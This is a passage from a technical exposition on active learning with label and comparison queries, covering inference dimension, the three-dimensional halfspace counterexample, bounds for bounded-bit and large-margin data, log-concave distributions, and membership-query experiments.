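The dichotomy describes what happens as ε goes to zero, and a finite k can still be large. Intervals of width at least 0.01 are on the logarithmic side even with labels alone, but Hanneke and Yang's lower bound for labels grows in proportion to the smaller of 1/ε and the star number s. Here s is around 200, so the bound keeps rising with 1/ε until the target error falls to about 0.5%. The finite star number starts to limit the number of labels needed only below that error.

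An infinite k concerns the worst distribution of the data, so it is compatible with Hanneke's result that labels alone can beat passive learning on a fixed distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) states this result as an expected error of o(1/m) after m labels, meaning that the error multiplied by m tends to zero. No passive method can achieve this for every class of finite VC dimension. The gain may still be much smaller than exponential, since an error of 1/(m log m) also satisfies the condition. Hopkins and colleagues recover logarithmic rates for particular distributions by weakening the definition of k to require only that a random sample very probably contains a redundant point.

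The upper bound also requires every answer to be correct. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 1%, a round of 43 queries contains at least one wrong answer about 35% of the time, and a run of 800 queries is free of errors only about once in 3,000 attempts. A single error can affect every label the learner infers in that round. Repeating the query may not reveal the error. A human expert may stick to an opinion, and in the noise models of Hopkins and colleagues, a repeated query always gets the same answer.

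The savings apply only to the number of queries. The learner still has to collect order 1/ε unlabelled examples, and the standard algorithm keeps them all in memory and tests each remaining one in every round. If the number remaining halves each round, a pool of a million points takes about two million tests, each a small linear program. A computer can do this quickly for points in the plane, but the work grows with 1/ε rather than log(1/ε).

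The memory requirement is easier to reduce. In *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries*, the learner reads examples from a stream and stores only a small subset that preserves its inferences, such as the five points on each side for half-planes. The subset's size does not depend on ε, but the learner must still read on the order of 1/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Kane and colleagues had asked whether every class with a finite inference dimension has a learner with bounded memory. The stream method is a partial answer, because it works only for classes where such a small subset always exists.

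## Halfspaces in three or more dimensions

Any five points in the plane include one whose label follows from answers about the other four, but in three dimensions no number of points guarantees this. For every n, Kane and colleagues construct n points in space on which comparisons help no more than labels do, so a learner may need n queries. The construction depends on scores of enormously different sizes, so it fails if the coordinates are whole numbers with few digits, or if no score is tiny compared with the largest. Under either condition, the number of queries is again logarithmic in n, although the bounds grow with the dimension.

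### The counterexample

The points (j, j²) for j = 1, …, n lie on a parabola, and a line can separate any one of them from the rest, as on Dasgupta's circle. For the point with j = i, such a line is given by the score 2(j − i)² − 1, which equals −1 at j = i and is at least 1 at every other whole number j. In the plane, the learner could again find i by comparing the scores of neighbouring points and moving in the direction in which the score falls.

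A third dimension makes it possible to hide that slope. Choose a large number M and put the jth point at

x_j = (M^j, j·M^j, j²·M^j).

This is the point (1, j, j²), stretched away from the origin by a factor of M^j. Stretching cannot carry a point across a boundary that passes through the origin, so it leaves the labels unchanged, but it multiplies the score by M^j. With the weights w_i = (2i² − 1, −4i, 2), the score of x_j is

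g_i(j) = M^j (2(j − i)² − 1).

For i from 1 to n, the function g_i makes only the point x_i negative, while g₀ makes every point positive. (Kane and colleagues print these functions with the opposite sign, which would swap the two labels.)

The bracket varies with i, but the factor M^j outweighs it. From one point to the next, the size of the bracket shrinks most between j = i − 2 and j = i − 1, where it drops from 7 to 1. If M is greater than 7, all n + 1 functions therefore rank the points in the same order of distance from the boundary. With four points and M = 20, the scores are:

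| Score function | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | 20 | 2,800 | 136,000 | 4,960,000 |
| g₁ | **−20** | 400 | 56,000 | 2,720,000 |
| g₂ | 20 | **−400** | 8,000 | 1,120,000 |
| g₃ | 140 | 400 | **−8,000** | 160,000 |
| g₄ | 340 | 2,800 | 8,000 | **−160,000** |

The absolute values in every row increase from left to right. If the annotator reports which of two points is nearer the boundary, as in Kane and colleagues' version, all five functions give the same answer to every comparison, so comparisons don't help tell them apart.

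A comparison of signed scores reveals no more than a label would. Suppose the true function is g₀ and the learner compares x₂ with x₃. x₃ scores higher under g₀, but also under g₁, g₂ and g₄, so the answer rules out only g₃. A label query on x₃ would also have ruled out g₃. In general, comparing x_i with a later point x_j eliminates only g_j. Each query of either kind eliminates one of the n alternatives, so the learner needs n queries. The general lower bound for comparisons gives only n/2.

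The same points work in higher dimensions if we set the extra coordinates to zero, and allowing an offset only gives the learner more candidates to rule out. Since n can be arbitrarily large, halfspaces in three or more dimensions have infinite inference dimension, so they fall on the 1/ε side of the dichotomy.

The example requires extreme numbers. Even with M = 8, the last of 1,000 points has a coordinate of about 10^909. The difficulty also disappears if the annotator can rescale scores before comparing them, as in *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems* (2018), because rescaling undoes the stretching. With ordinary comparisons, the learner needs some limit on the points or on their scores.

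### Points with few bits

Suppose that every coordinate is a whole number from 0 to N, so that a point in d dimensions takes about d log₂ N bits to write down. Kane and colleagues prove that the inference dimension is then at most any even k for which

2^(k/2) > 2(kN + 1)^d.

This makes k of order d log(Nd). The proof uses the pigeonhole principle.

Among any k points, at least m = k/2 have the same label, say positive. If we number these x₁, …, x_m from the lowest score to the highest, the score cannot fall along any step s_i = x_{i+1} − x_i.

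The m − 1 steps have 2^(m−1) subsets. Adding up the steps in any subset gives a vector of d whole numbers between −mN and mN, so there are at most (2mN + 1)^d possible sums. The condition on k ensures there are more subsets than possible sums, so two different subsets must have the same sum.

Let s_p be the last step that belongs to one of the two subsets but not the other. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

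a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_p s_p = 0,

where every a_i is −1, 0 or 1, and we can choose the order of subtraction so that a_p = −1. Adding x_{p+1} − x₁ = s₁ + … + s_p to both sides cancels the last step and leaves

x_{p+1} − x₁ = (a₁ + 1)s₁ + … + (a_{p−1} + 1)s_{p−1}.

Every coefficient on the right is 0, 1 or 2, so the steps from the positive point x₁ to x_{p+1} never lower the score, and x_{p+1} must be positive too. These steps involve only x₁, …, x_p, so the learner can infer the label of x_{p+1} without asking about it.

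For example, suppose a score adds up points for two symptoms, and the four possible patients, in increasing order of score, are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The first and third steps are both (1,0), since each adds the first symptom. If adding the first symptom doesn't lower the score of a patient with no symptoms, it doesn't lower the score of a patient with the second symptom either. So if (0,1) is labeled positive, (1,1) must be positive too.

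An offset cancels in every step, so the bound applies unchanged to halfspaces in three dimensions that need not pass through the origin. For example, a colour on a screen consists of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which gives about 16.8 million colours. With d = 3 and N = 255, the condition holds for k = 90. With random samples of 2k = 180 points, the learner needs about 22,000 queries on average to label every colour. Doubling the number of bits per channel to 16 raises k only to 142.

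In the counterexample, by contrast, the coordinates grow so fast that no two sets of steps have the same sum. With M = 8, whole numbers of about 3n bits are enough to build n points with no inferable label. The inference dimension in three dimensions therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of bits, so the theorem gives the right rate up to a constant factor.

### Labelling a hypercube

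The theorem is most striking for the hypercube {0,1}^d, whose corners are the possible lists of d yes/no answers. A threshold function on the hypercube adds up a weight for each "yes" and gives a positive label if the total reaches a cut-off. For d = 20 there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, corners. A learner that can ask only for labels may have to query all of them, since a flat boundary can separate any single corner from the rest.

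With comparisons, the condition on k gives k = 340 for d = 20 and k = 550 for d = 30. The general bound from the previous section, 2q(4k) log₂ n, is then about 0.6 million queries for 20 items, 41% fewer than the number of labels. For 30 items, it is 1.6 million queries, compared with 1.07 billion labels. The bound is useless for small cubes because it can exceed the number of labels. With ten items, it is over 100,000 queries, but there are only 1,024 profiles to label.

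The smaller samples and Fredman's sorting method, both from Kane and colleagues' paper on linear decision trees, reduce these figures considerably. Fredman's method sorts m points with at most 2m + log₂ P comparisons, where P is the number of possible orders of the points. For linear scores in d dimensions, P is at most (2e·m²)^d. Sorting 680 points for d = 20 therefore takes at most about 1,800 comparisons, compared with about 6,400 for an ordinary method.

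| Queries to label the whole hypercube | d = 20 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, worst case | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Comparisons, general bound | 621,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Comparisons, samples of 2k points | 58,000 | 212,000 |
| The same with Fredman's sorting | 24,000 | 76,000 |
| Minimum for any yes/no questions | 340 | 793 |

The three rows for comparisons are upper bounds on the average number of queries. The last row comes from counting the threshold functions on the hypercube. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020) proves that the number of these functions approaches twice the number of ways to choose d things from 2^d − 1. The logarithm of this number is close to the minimum number of yes/no answers needed to tell the functions apart. As d grows, this minimum is of order d², while the best bound for comparisons is of order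 d² log d. Kane and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor of log d is unnecessary.

#### Running time

These figures do not include computation time. For d = 30, testing every unlabelled corner in the first round means solving about a billion linear programs, and the number doubles with each additional item. Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner could find all the labels, in some compressed form, in time polynomial in d.

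A problem that needs few queries may not need little computation. The SUBSET-SUM problem asks whether some of d given numbers add up to zero. If we use the numbers as weights, each corner of the hypercube picks out a subset, and its score is the subset's sum. Order d² log d comparisons and sign checks are enough to determine whether every sum is positive, negative or zero. Yet SUBSET-SUM is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems that appear to have none. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the inference dimension to show that order d² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the lightest set in any family of subsets of d items. For some families, deciding which comparisons to make and what they imply may still take exponential time.

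The problem becomes much easier if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in many checklists. Cohen-Addad and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that runs in time polynomial in d and the largest weight. It relies on an annotator who reports ties. When two profiles tie, the difference between them is a direction in which the score doesn't change, and the learner can use such directions to work out other ties without asking.

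Suppose each of 20 items has an integer weight between −3 and 3, so the total can take at most 61 values. The learner repeatedly picks a profile whose total it cannot yet work out and uses binary search to place it among the totals found so far, which takes at most six comparisons. Each search finds either a new total, which can happen at most 61 times, or a new direction along which the total does not change, which can happen at most 20 times. The learner can therefore sort all 1,048,576 profiles into groups with equal totals using fewer than 500 comparisons, then find the cut-off with six labels.

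### A gap around the boundary

Kane and colleagues' other condition limits the scores instead of the coordinates. The minimal ratio of a set of points is

η = (smallest absolute score) / (largest absolute score).

The ratio is close to 1 if all the points are about equally far from the boundary, and close to 0 if some are much closer than others. Under g₀ in the table above, it is 20/4,960,000, or about four in a million, and it shrinks exponentially as the counterexample gets larger.

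If the learner knows that the minimal ratio is at least η, the inference dimension is of order d log d · log(1/η). The points can have coordinates of any length. The bound depends on η only logarithmically, so a ratio of one in a million gives a bound three times as large as a ratio of one in a hundred.

The proof again looks for two sets of steps with the same sum, but with arbitrary real coordinates, two sums need never coincide exactly. A known η lets the learner work with sums that nearly coincide. Suppose x₁, …, x_m are positive points in increasing order of score, and

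x = x₁ + a₁s₁ + … + a_{m−1}s_{m−1},

where some coefficients may be negative but none is below −η. The steps together raise the score by f(x_m) − f(x₁), so the negative coefficients can lower it by at most η times that amount. Hence

f(x) ≥ f(x₁) − η[f(x_m) − f(x₁)] > −η f(x_m).

If x were negative, its score would be at most −η f(x_m), because every score has absolute value at least η times the largest. So x must be positive.

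Kane and colleagues then compare volumes to show that two sums nearly coincide. In outline, they take D to be the smallest convex shape that contains all the differences between two of the m points. For each of the 2^(m−1) subsets of steps, they place a copy of D, shrunk to a small multiple of η, at the sum of those steps. Each copy has a volume of order η^d times that of D, and all the copies fit inside an enlargement of D by a factor of about m, which has about m^d times the volume of D. Once 2^m is large enough compared with (m/η)^d, the total volume of the copies exceeds that of the enlarged shape, so two copies must overlap. Their centres then differ by a combination of steps with coefficients of order η. The rest of the proof follows the earlier one, with some extra bookkeeping to ensure that the inferred point isn't used in its own proof.

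The learner uses the minimal ratio η in its inferences, so it can infer false labels if it assumes a value that is too high. By contrast, with short coordinates every inference follows from the cone rule and is correct for any linear score, so the number of bits affects only how many queries the learner needs.

The learner also cannot ignore η and rely on the cone rule alone. Suppose the true score is g₀ plus a huge constant. All scores are then nearly equal, so the minimal ratio is close to 1. But each of g₁, …, g_n still matches every answer about the points whose labels it leaves unchanged, so the learner can infer nothing from the cone rule. The learner can rule these functions out only by knowing that no score is relatively small.

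### Large margins in many dimensions

Learning theory more often measures the gap around a boundary by the margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. If the boundary passes through the origin, no point is further from it than from the origin itself. When the farthest point is at distance ρ from the origin, it follows that

γ/ρ ≤ η.

A large margin relative to ρ therefore guarantees a large minimal ratio, and the theorem holds with γ/ρ in place of η. But the minimal ratio can be much larger than γ/ρ. For example, in 100 dimensions, take the 100 points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and let the weights alternate between 1 and −1. Every score is then 1 or −1, so η = 1, but each point is only 0.1 from the boundary.

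Kane and colleagues show that the bound here must depend on the number of dimensions, unlike many bounds based on the margin. They place n points on the unit sphere in n + 1 dimensions. Each point has two nonzero coordinates, both equal to 1/√2. One is nonzero only for that point, and the other is nonzero for all the points.

A weight of −1/2 on the shared coordinate makes every point negative. A weight of −j/(10n²) on the jth point's own coordinate puts the points in a fixed order. To make only the ith point positive, we change the weight on its own coordinate to 1 + i/(10n²). This flips the sign of its score without changing the magnitude, and no other score changes. As in three dimensions, each query rules out only one of the n alternatives, so the learner needs n queries.

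The margin is above 0.3 for each of these functions, which is large for points on a sphere of radius 1. The minimal ratio is even better, at about 0.9998 for 1,000 points. The coordinates are also short, since multiplying every point by √2 turns them all into zeros and ones. Neither condition helps, because there are so many dimensions. An individual coordinate works like a yes/no feature that identifies a single customer. It lets the classifier make an exception for one example without affecting the rest, so a learner cannot detect the exception from answers about other examples.

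### How often real data meet the conditions

A learner can check the limit on bits before making any queries, because it depends only on the unlabelled points. Counts, ratings, yes/no answers and pixel values all meet the limit. In their later paper, Kane and colleagues also give a version for points with whole-number coordinates whose absolute values add up to at most w, for which k is of order d log w. *Revisiting Weighted Information Extraction* (2024) applies this version to listing text search results in order of weight. If a document is represented by the number of times each word appears in it, w is the length of the document.

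The number of bits must be counted for whole numbers written out in full. Computers usually store measurements in floating-point format, which keeps the exponent separate and can therefore fit a very wide range of sizes into 64 bits. With M = 8, more than 600 points of the three-dimensional counterexample fit into 64-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding measurements to a fixed number of decimal places avoids this problem, provided that the rounding doesn't move any point across the boundary.

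The number of features is likely to be a bigger obstacle in practice than the number of bits. With 20 yes/no features, a round with Fredman's sorting takes about 2,500 queries and is guaranteed to label half of the remaining points on average, so the theorem guarantees no saving unless the pool has more than about 5,000 examples. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, d = 784 and the bound on k is about 36,000, so a single sample would contain about 73,000 images. A particular pool may have a much smaller inference dimension, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

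The minimal ratio is harder to verify because it depends on the hidden score. Most large pools are unlikely to have a wide gap around the boundary, since the nearest example tends to be closer when there are more examples. But the query bound grows only logarithmically as the gap narrows. If the scores of n examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the smallest absolute score is typically around 1/n. The factor log(1/η) is then about log n, and the total number of queries grows roughly as the square of log n.

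The learner still has to choose η without seeing the scores. If the scores are evenly spread, η = 1/(100n) is safe with a probability of at least 99%. With a million examples, this raises log(1/η) by only about a third compared with η = 1/n. This choice requires an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Hopkins and colleagues state in their results for random examples.

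## Results for well-behaved data distributions

The counterexample in three dimensions is a special arrangement of points that random data rarely resemble. In their paper on the power of comparisons, Hopkins and colleagues assume that the examples come from a distribution that meets two mild conditions, and they bound the probability that a random sample contains no redundant point. This probability is so small that the number of queries is again close to logarithmic in 1/ε, in any number of dimensions. The learner doesn't need to know how many bits the coordinates have or how wide the gap around the boundary is.

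### Average inference dimension

The inference dimension requires every set of k points to contain one whose label follows from the others. The average version measures how often a random set fails to contain such a point. A class of score functions and a data distribution have average inference dimension g(n) if, for every score function f in the class,

Pr[in a random sample of n points, no label follows from answers about the other n − 1] ≤ g(n).

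Despite its name, g is a function, and smaller values are better. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, suggested calling it an "inference dimension tail bound" instead.

A single good sample is not enough for the halving algorithm, because the points left after a few rounds are no longer a random draw. The algorithm needs every group of k points in the pool to contain a redundant one. A union bound shows that this is likely. A pool of N random points has C(N, k) groups of size k. Each group is itself a random sample of k points, so it fails with probability at most g(k). The probability that at least one group fails is therefore at most

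C(N, k) · g(k).

If no group fails, the pool behaves as if the inference dimension were k for the true score function, and the earlier bound of 2q(4k) log₂ N queries applies.

The union bound, C(N, k)·g(k), is useful only if g shrinks quickly. If g(k) were 2^(−k), the bound for a large pool of N points would stay above 1 until k reached about 77% of N. If instead g(k) = 2^(−k²/100) and the pool has a million points, C(N, k) is less than 2^(20k), so k = 2,100 makes the probability of failure less than 2^(−2,100). Doubling the pool raises the required k by only about 100.

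With labels alone and data spread evenly over a convex shape, the exponent of g(k) is of order k log k, so the union bound requires k to grow like a power of N. With comparisons, Hopkins and colleagues get an exponent of order k², so k only has to grow like log N.

### Two conditions on the data

Their theorem holds if, for some constants c₁ and c₂ and every α > 0,

1. Pr[x is farther than dα from the origin] ≤ c₁/α, and
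2. Pr[x is within α of H] ≤ c₂α for every hyperplane H.

It is enough for the data to meet these conditions after we shift, rotate or stretch the coordinates, because a linear score remains linear under such changes.

The first condition limits how much of the data is far away. It allows heavy tails, since any distribution with a finite average distance from the origin satisfies it. The second limits how much of the data is near any hyperplane, or flat boundary. For a standard Gaussian, the probability that a point is within α of a hyperplane is at most about 0.8α. Both conditions hold for all log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm), which include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes.

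The second condition fails if any single point has positive probability, because a hyperplane through that point has a fixed share of the data within every distance α. This excludes yes/no features, star ratings and pixel values, but the theorem on points with few bits covers such data. The condition also fails if one feature is an exact linear function of the others, although removing that feature solves the problem.

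The constants affect the query bound only through their logarithms. If we spread each of the n points in the three-dimensional counterexample into a tiny ball, the data meet both conditions for some c₁ and c₂. But the distances from the origin still differ by a factor of about M^n, so at least one constant must be exponentially large in n. Its logarithm is then proportional to n, and the theorem no longer guarantees a reduction in queries.

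### Dropping the nearest and farthest thirds

The proof reduces the case of random data to the minimal-ratio theorem. For a million points drawn from a standard Gaussian, with a boundary through the centre, the minimal ratio is typically a few ten-millionths. If we drop the nearest third and the farthest third of the points from the boundary, the remaining distances range from about 0.43 to 0.97, and the ratio rises to about 0.45.

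The theorem requires much less than that. A minimal ratio of 2^(−cn/(d log d)), where c is a constant, is enough for the remaining n/3 points to include a redundant one. The ratio can be smaller only if one of two things happens. Let r be a radius of order 2^(c′n/(d log d)), for a suitable constant c′.

- A third of the sample lies farther than r from the origin. By the first condition, each point does so with probability at most c₁d/r.
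- A third of the sample lies within 1/r² of the boundary. By the second condition, each point does so with probability at most c₂/r².

(If the boundary is itself far outside the ball of radius r, the points in the ball are all at similar distances from it, and their ratio is at least 1/3.)

In either case, n/3 independent points must all do something that has a probability of roughly 2^(−c′n/(d log d)) or less. Multiplying these n/3 probabilities gives an exponent of order n². There are fewer than 2^n ways to choose which third of the points is involved, which is too few to matter. Hence, once n is at least of order d log² d,

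g(n) ≤ 2^(−Ω(n²/(d log d))),

where Ω hides a constant factor. The learner itself never drops any points, and it doesn't need to know which ones are nearest the boundary.

The minimal-ratio theorem covers only boundaries whose ratio is at least η, so the NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a boundary with a much smaller ratio could fit the same answers, and whether the learner has to know η. A further step in the proof seems to settle both questions. Hopkins and colleagues use a finite grid of boundaries to show that, in a random sample, very probably no large share of the points lies very close to any boundary or very far from the origin. Any boundary that fits the answers keeps the points on each side in the same order, so the dropped points are still nearer or farther than the middle ones. If such a boundary had a tiny ratio on the middle points, a large share of the sample would have to lie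 very close to it or very far from the origin, which the grid argument rules out. With slightly different constants, the learner can therefore use the ordinary linear program to infer the redundant label without knowing η.

The union bound now gives a k of order d log d · log N. The total number of queries is of order d log² N, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. One factor of log N comes from the number of rounds and the other from the sample size.

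A reliable learner also has to label new examples from outside the pool. If a new example were added to the pool, the algorithm would be as likely to infer its label without querying it as that of any other point, by the same symmetry argument as before. This is very likely, because the algorithm labels almost the whole pool and queries only a small fraction of it. Leaving the example out of the pool can only make the inference more likely. To abstain on at most a fraction ε of new examples, the learner needs a pool of order d/ε and about d log²(1/ε) queries, again ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

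If the data violate the two conditions, the learner may need more queries or abstain more often, but its labels are still correct as long as the answers are correct and the score is linear. Hopkins and colleagues later extended the method to noisy answers. It is still open whether a large average inference dimension forces a learner to make many queries, as a large inference dimension does.

### Labels and comparisons on a ball

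The uniform distribution over a ball meets both conditions, and Hopkins and colleagues use it to compare kinds of learner. In the table, "comparisons" means labels and comparisons together. The passive rows give the number of random examples, which come with all the answers about them, and the active rows give the number of queries. The entries omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors, and the constants for labels also depend on d.

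| | Ordinary learner with error ε | Reliable learner that abstains on a share ε |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, passive | d/ε | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) |
| Labels, active | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) |
| Comparisons, passive | at least 1/ε | at least 1/ε, at most d/ε |
| Comparisons, active | d log(1/ε) | at most d log²(1/ε) |

Active learning with labels alone still takes a power of 1/ε queries, and so does passive learning with comparisons. A learner must be able to make comparisons and choose which ones to make to reduce this to d log(1/ε). No method based on yes/no questions could use far fewer, because describing a halfspace to within error ε takes about d log(1/ε) bits.

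The exponent for active labels comes from counting caps, the pieces that a flat boundary cuts off the ball. A cap of height h is about √h wide, so its volume is of order h^((d+1)/2). A cap that holds a share ε of the ball therefore has a height of order ε^(2/(d+1)), and about (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) such caps fit on the surface without overlapping. If one of them is negative, a learner that can only ask for labels must query points in a large share of the caps to find it.

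In the plane, the exponent is only 1/3, and Hopkins and colleagues give a method that achieves it. The learner queries the corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the disc. With 19 corners, any line that leaves them all on one side cuts off less than 0.1% of the disc. If the corners have different labels, the learner uses two binary searches to find where the line crosses the edge of the disc. When all the data lie on the edge, as in Dasgupta's circle, the same error takes about 1,000 labels. For an error of 0.1%, the formula for the ball gives 10 queries in two dimensions, about 285 in ten and about 870 in a hundred. Comparisons therefore offer little advantage over labels alone in the plane unless ε is very small, but the advantage grows with the dimension.

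For Gaussian data, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* gives a stronger lower bound that depends on the dimension d. With a pool of m examples, an active learner needs about d/(ε log m) labels in the worst case, up to other logarithmic factors. A passive learner needs about d/ε, so active learning saves substantially only if the pool is exponentially large in some power of d. This is because finding a point on the smaller side of the boundary takes about 1/p labels, where p is the share of the data on that side. In many dimensions, two random points are almost always at nearly right angles to each other, so finding the first such point helps little in finding the second. The learner needs about 1/p more labels for each one until it has found roughly d of them.

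The label bounds for the ball hold even if the learner may query any point inside it. They are consistent with the log(1/ε) bound of Wang and Dughmi for made-up points in the plane, because those points come from a square. Any line that crosses a square cuts off at least one corner, so querying the four corners reveals whether both labels occur. A ball has no corners, so this check is unavailable. With Gaussian data, a learner could find the smaller side by querying points extremely far from the origin, but *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* notes that even a tiny amount of noise can defeat this strategy.

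### Why passive comparisons are not enough

The proof of the lower bound for passive comparisons uses two parallel boundaries. One just touches the ball, so every point is positive. The other cuts off a cap containing a 2ε fraction of the ball, and the points in the cap are negative. Suppose the true boundary is equally likely to be either one.

The two score functions differ only by a constant, so every comparison has the same answer under both. Their labels differ only inside the cap. Among m random examples, the probability that at least one falls in the cap is at most 2εm, which is at most 1/4 when m ≤ 1/(8ε).

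So with probability at least 3/4, the learner gets the same answers under both boundaries. The classifier it returns labels at least half of the cap positive or at least half of it negative, so its error is at least ε under one of the two boundaries. That boundary is the true one with probability 1/2, so the learner fails with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. A lower failure probability requires more than 1/(8ε) examples, which is 125 for an error of 0.1%.

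An active learner also needs order 1/ε examples, because its pool has to include a point from the cap. But it can use comparisons to find the lowest-scoring point in the pool and then query only that point's label, while a passive learner needs the labels of all the others too.

### Learning the direction, then the offset

In the thin-cap example, comparisons can reveal the direction of the boundary, but only a label can reveal its offset. The ordinary learner of Hopkins and colleagues finds the direction and offset separately, and it works for any log-concave distribution.

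#### The direction

The learner draws pairs of examples and asks which example in each pair scores higher. The answer is the label of the difference between the two examples under a homogeneous halfspace with the true direction. These differences also have a log-concave distribution, so the problem becomes learning that halfspace from labels.

Classifying the differences between pairs of points is much easier than the original problem, because the learner never has to search for a rare label. Swapping the points in a pair reverses the answer, so half of all differences are positive, however unbalanced the original labels are.

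*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) provides the algorithm for this step. The algorithm starts with a rough guess and then queries only points in a narrow band around the guessed boundary. Balcan and Long prove that if the guess is off by an angle α, almost all the points it mislabels lie in a band whose width is proportional to α. More precisely, for any c₁ > 0 there is a c₂ such that the mislabelled points farther than c₂α from the guessed boundary have a total probability below c₁α. A batch of labels from the band is therefore enough to shrink the angle by a constant factor, and the learner can then use a narrower band.

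In this setting, the learner looks for pairs whose difference lies in the band. It can find them without making any queries, because it knows the coordinates of all the examples. The number of comparisons is of order

(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

#### The offset

Let u be the direction the learner has found. The learner draws on the order of 1/ε fresh examples and sorts them by u·x, which again takes no queries. If u were exactly right, the labels would switch only once along the sorted list, and a binary search would find the switch with about log₂(1/ε) labels.

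Because u is slightly wrong, a few labels near the switch may be out of order. Hopkins and colleagues therefore have the learner find the direction to within an angle of order ε/log(1/ε). With probability at least 2/3, every out-of-order example in the sample is then within ε/8 of the ideal cut, and there are correctly labelled examples just beyond this distance on both sides. The search may choose a slightly wrong cut, but the resulting offset error affects at most a fraction ε/4 of the data. Repeating the search on order log(1/δ) fresh samples and taking the median offset raises the probability of success to 1 − δ. These searches add few labels to the number used in the first step.

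Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor who labels photographs of randomly chosen patients will see about one diseased patient per 1,000 labels. But even comparing two healthy patients gives information about the direction of the linear classifier, as long as the doctor's sense of who looks healthier follows the same linear score that separates diseased patients from healthy ones. Once the learner knows the direction, it can find the threshold with a binary search through 5,000 patients, which takes about 13 labels.

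Unlike the reliable learner, this method requires knowing the data's distribution in order to rescale the data, unless they already have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. Its error bound also depends on the data being log-concave, whereas the reliable learner's labels are correct for any data.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the paper needs this algorithm, since a reliable learner can serve as an ordinary one by guessing whenever it would abstain. For log-concave data, the two-step method reduces the bound by about a factor of log(1/ε) and some smaller factors.

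### The cost of never being wrong

In high dimensions, a learner that uses only label queries needs a very large number of them to be reliable. If every label so far is positive, the learner can infer labels only inside the convex hull of the queried points, because a boundary could separate any point outside the hull from them.

The best strategy is to spread n queries evenly over the surface of the ball. Neighbouring points are then a distance ρ apart, where ρ^(d−1) is of order 1/n. The flat faces of their convex hull lie of order ρ² below the surface, so the hull misses a fraction of the ball of order n^(−2/(d−1)). For this fraction to be at most ε, n must be of order (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). Random points cover the surface less efficiently, so the exponent for a passive learner is larger, at (d+1)/2.

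Comparisons let the learner use the cone rule to infer labels outside the hull. The table below evaluates the formulas for ten dimensions and ε = 1%. The formulas leave out constants, so only large differences are meaningful.

| d = 10, ε = 1% | Ordinary learner | Reliable learner |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, active | 43 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Comparisons, active | 66 | 440 |

With labels, requiring reliability raises the exponent of 1/ε from 9/11 to 9/2. With comparisons, it adds only a factor of log(1/ε) and some smaller logarithmic factors. Comparisons also help a passive reliable learner, reducing the number of examples given by its formula from 10¹¹ to at most 1,000. This is consistent with the thin-cap argument, which shows only that a passive learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε examples.

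### Simulations

Hopkins and colleagues also tested a version of the reliable learner on simulated data. In each trial, they drew a pool of points uniformly from a ball, chose a random hyperplane tangent to it as the boundary, and counted the queries the learner needed to label the whole pool. They averaged each result over 500 trials. The learner starts with samples of d + 1 points and doubles the sample size whenever a round labels fewer than half of the remaining points, so it doesn't require the inference dimension as an input.

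In three dimensions, with pools of up to 1,024 points, they report that learning with comparisons took exponentially fewer queries than learning with labels alone. In a second test, they fixed the pool at 256 points and varied the dimension. The number of queries with comparisons grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, as the theory predicts.

A tangent boundary leaves the whole ball on one side, so every point in every trial had the same label. This is a hard case for a learner that can only ask for labels, because it must query every corner of the pool's convex hull. In three dimensions, a random pool of n points has on the order of √n corners. The simulations therefore measure how many queries it takes to confirm that all the labels are the same, not how well the learner finds a boundary that runs through the data.

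The pools are also too small to establish the growth rates. At 1,024 points, √n is 32 and log₂² n is 100, so the formulas without constants would favour labels. Comparisons still did better in the simulations, which is evidence that the constants favour them, at least for this distribution. The simulated answers were always correct and came from an exactly linear score. The paper includes no tests on heavy-tailed data or with human annotators.

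## Richer queries than comparisons

On the worst arrangements of points in three dimensions, comparisons don't help a learner, so it needs more informative questions. The most powerful option is to allow any yes/no question. About 40 such questions would be enough to label a million points in the plane, but to answer the first one, a person would have to check whether their taste matches any of some 500 billion labellings.

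A membership query asks for only one label, but on an example that the learner makes up.

### Baum and Lang's experiment

Baum and Lang tested an algorithm that learns a neural network partly by making up inputs and asking for their labels. They first ran it on simulated targets, where a computer answers every query correctly. On targets with 100 or 200 inputs, it compared favourably with ordinary training by backpropagation, which was still stuck after 150 hours of computing time with networks that fitted only 90% of the training data.

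Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits and failed because people's answers were very inconsistent. A typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7.

Efficient queries tend to be ambiguous images, as a binary search shows. Suppose the learner has a real 5 and a real 7. It queries the image halfway between them, then perhaps the one a quarter of the way along. Each answer halves the range in which the label can change, so after ten queries the range is about a thousandth of the original distance. The images become more ambiguous as they get closer to the point where the label changes. Choosing queries from a pool of real digits limits the problem, because few handwritten digits are halfway between a 5 and a 7.

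One remedy is to accept "I don't know" as an answer. Angluin and colleagues argue that if a person can't classify a blur, it doesn't matter how the final classifier labels it. They also show that, for one class of concepts, wrong answers can increase the number of queries needed by more than any polynomial, compared with omitted answers alone.

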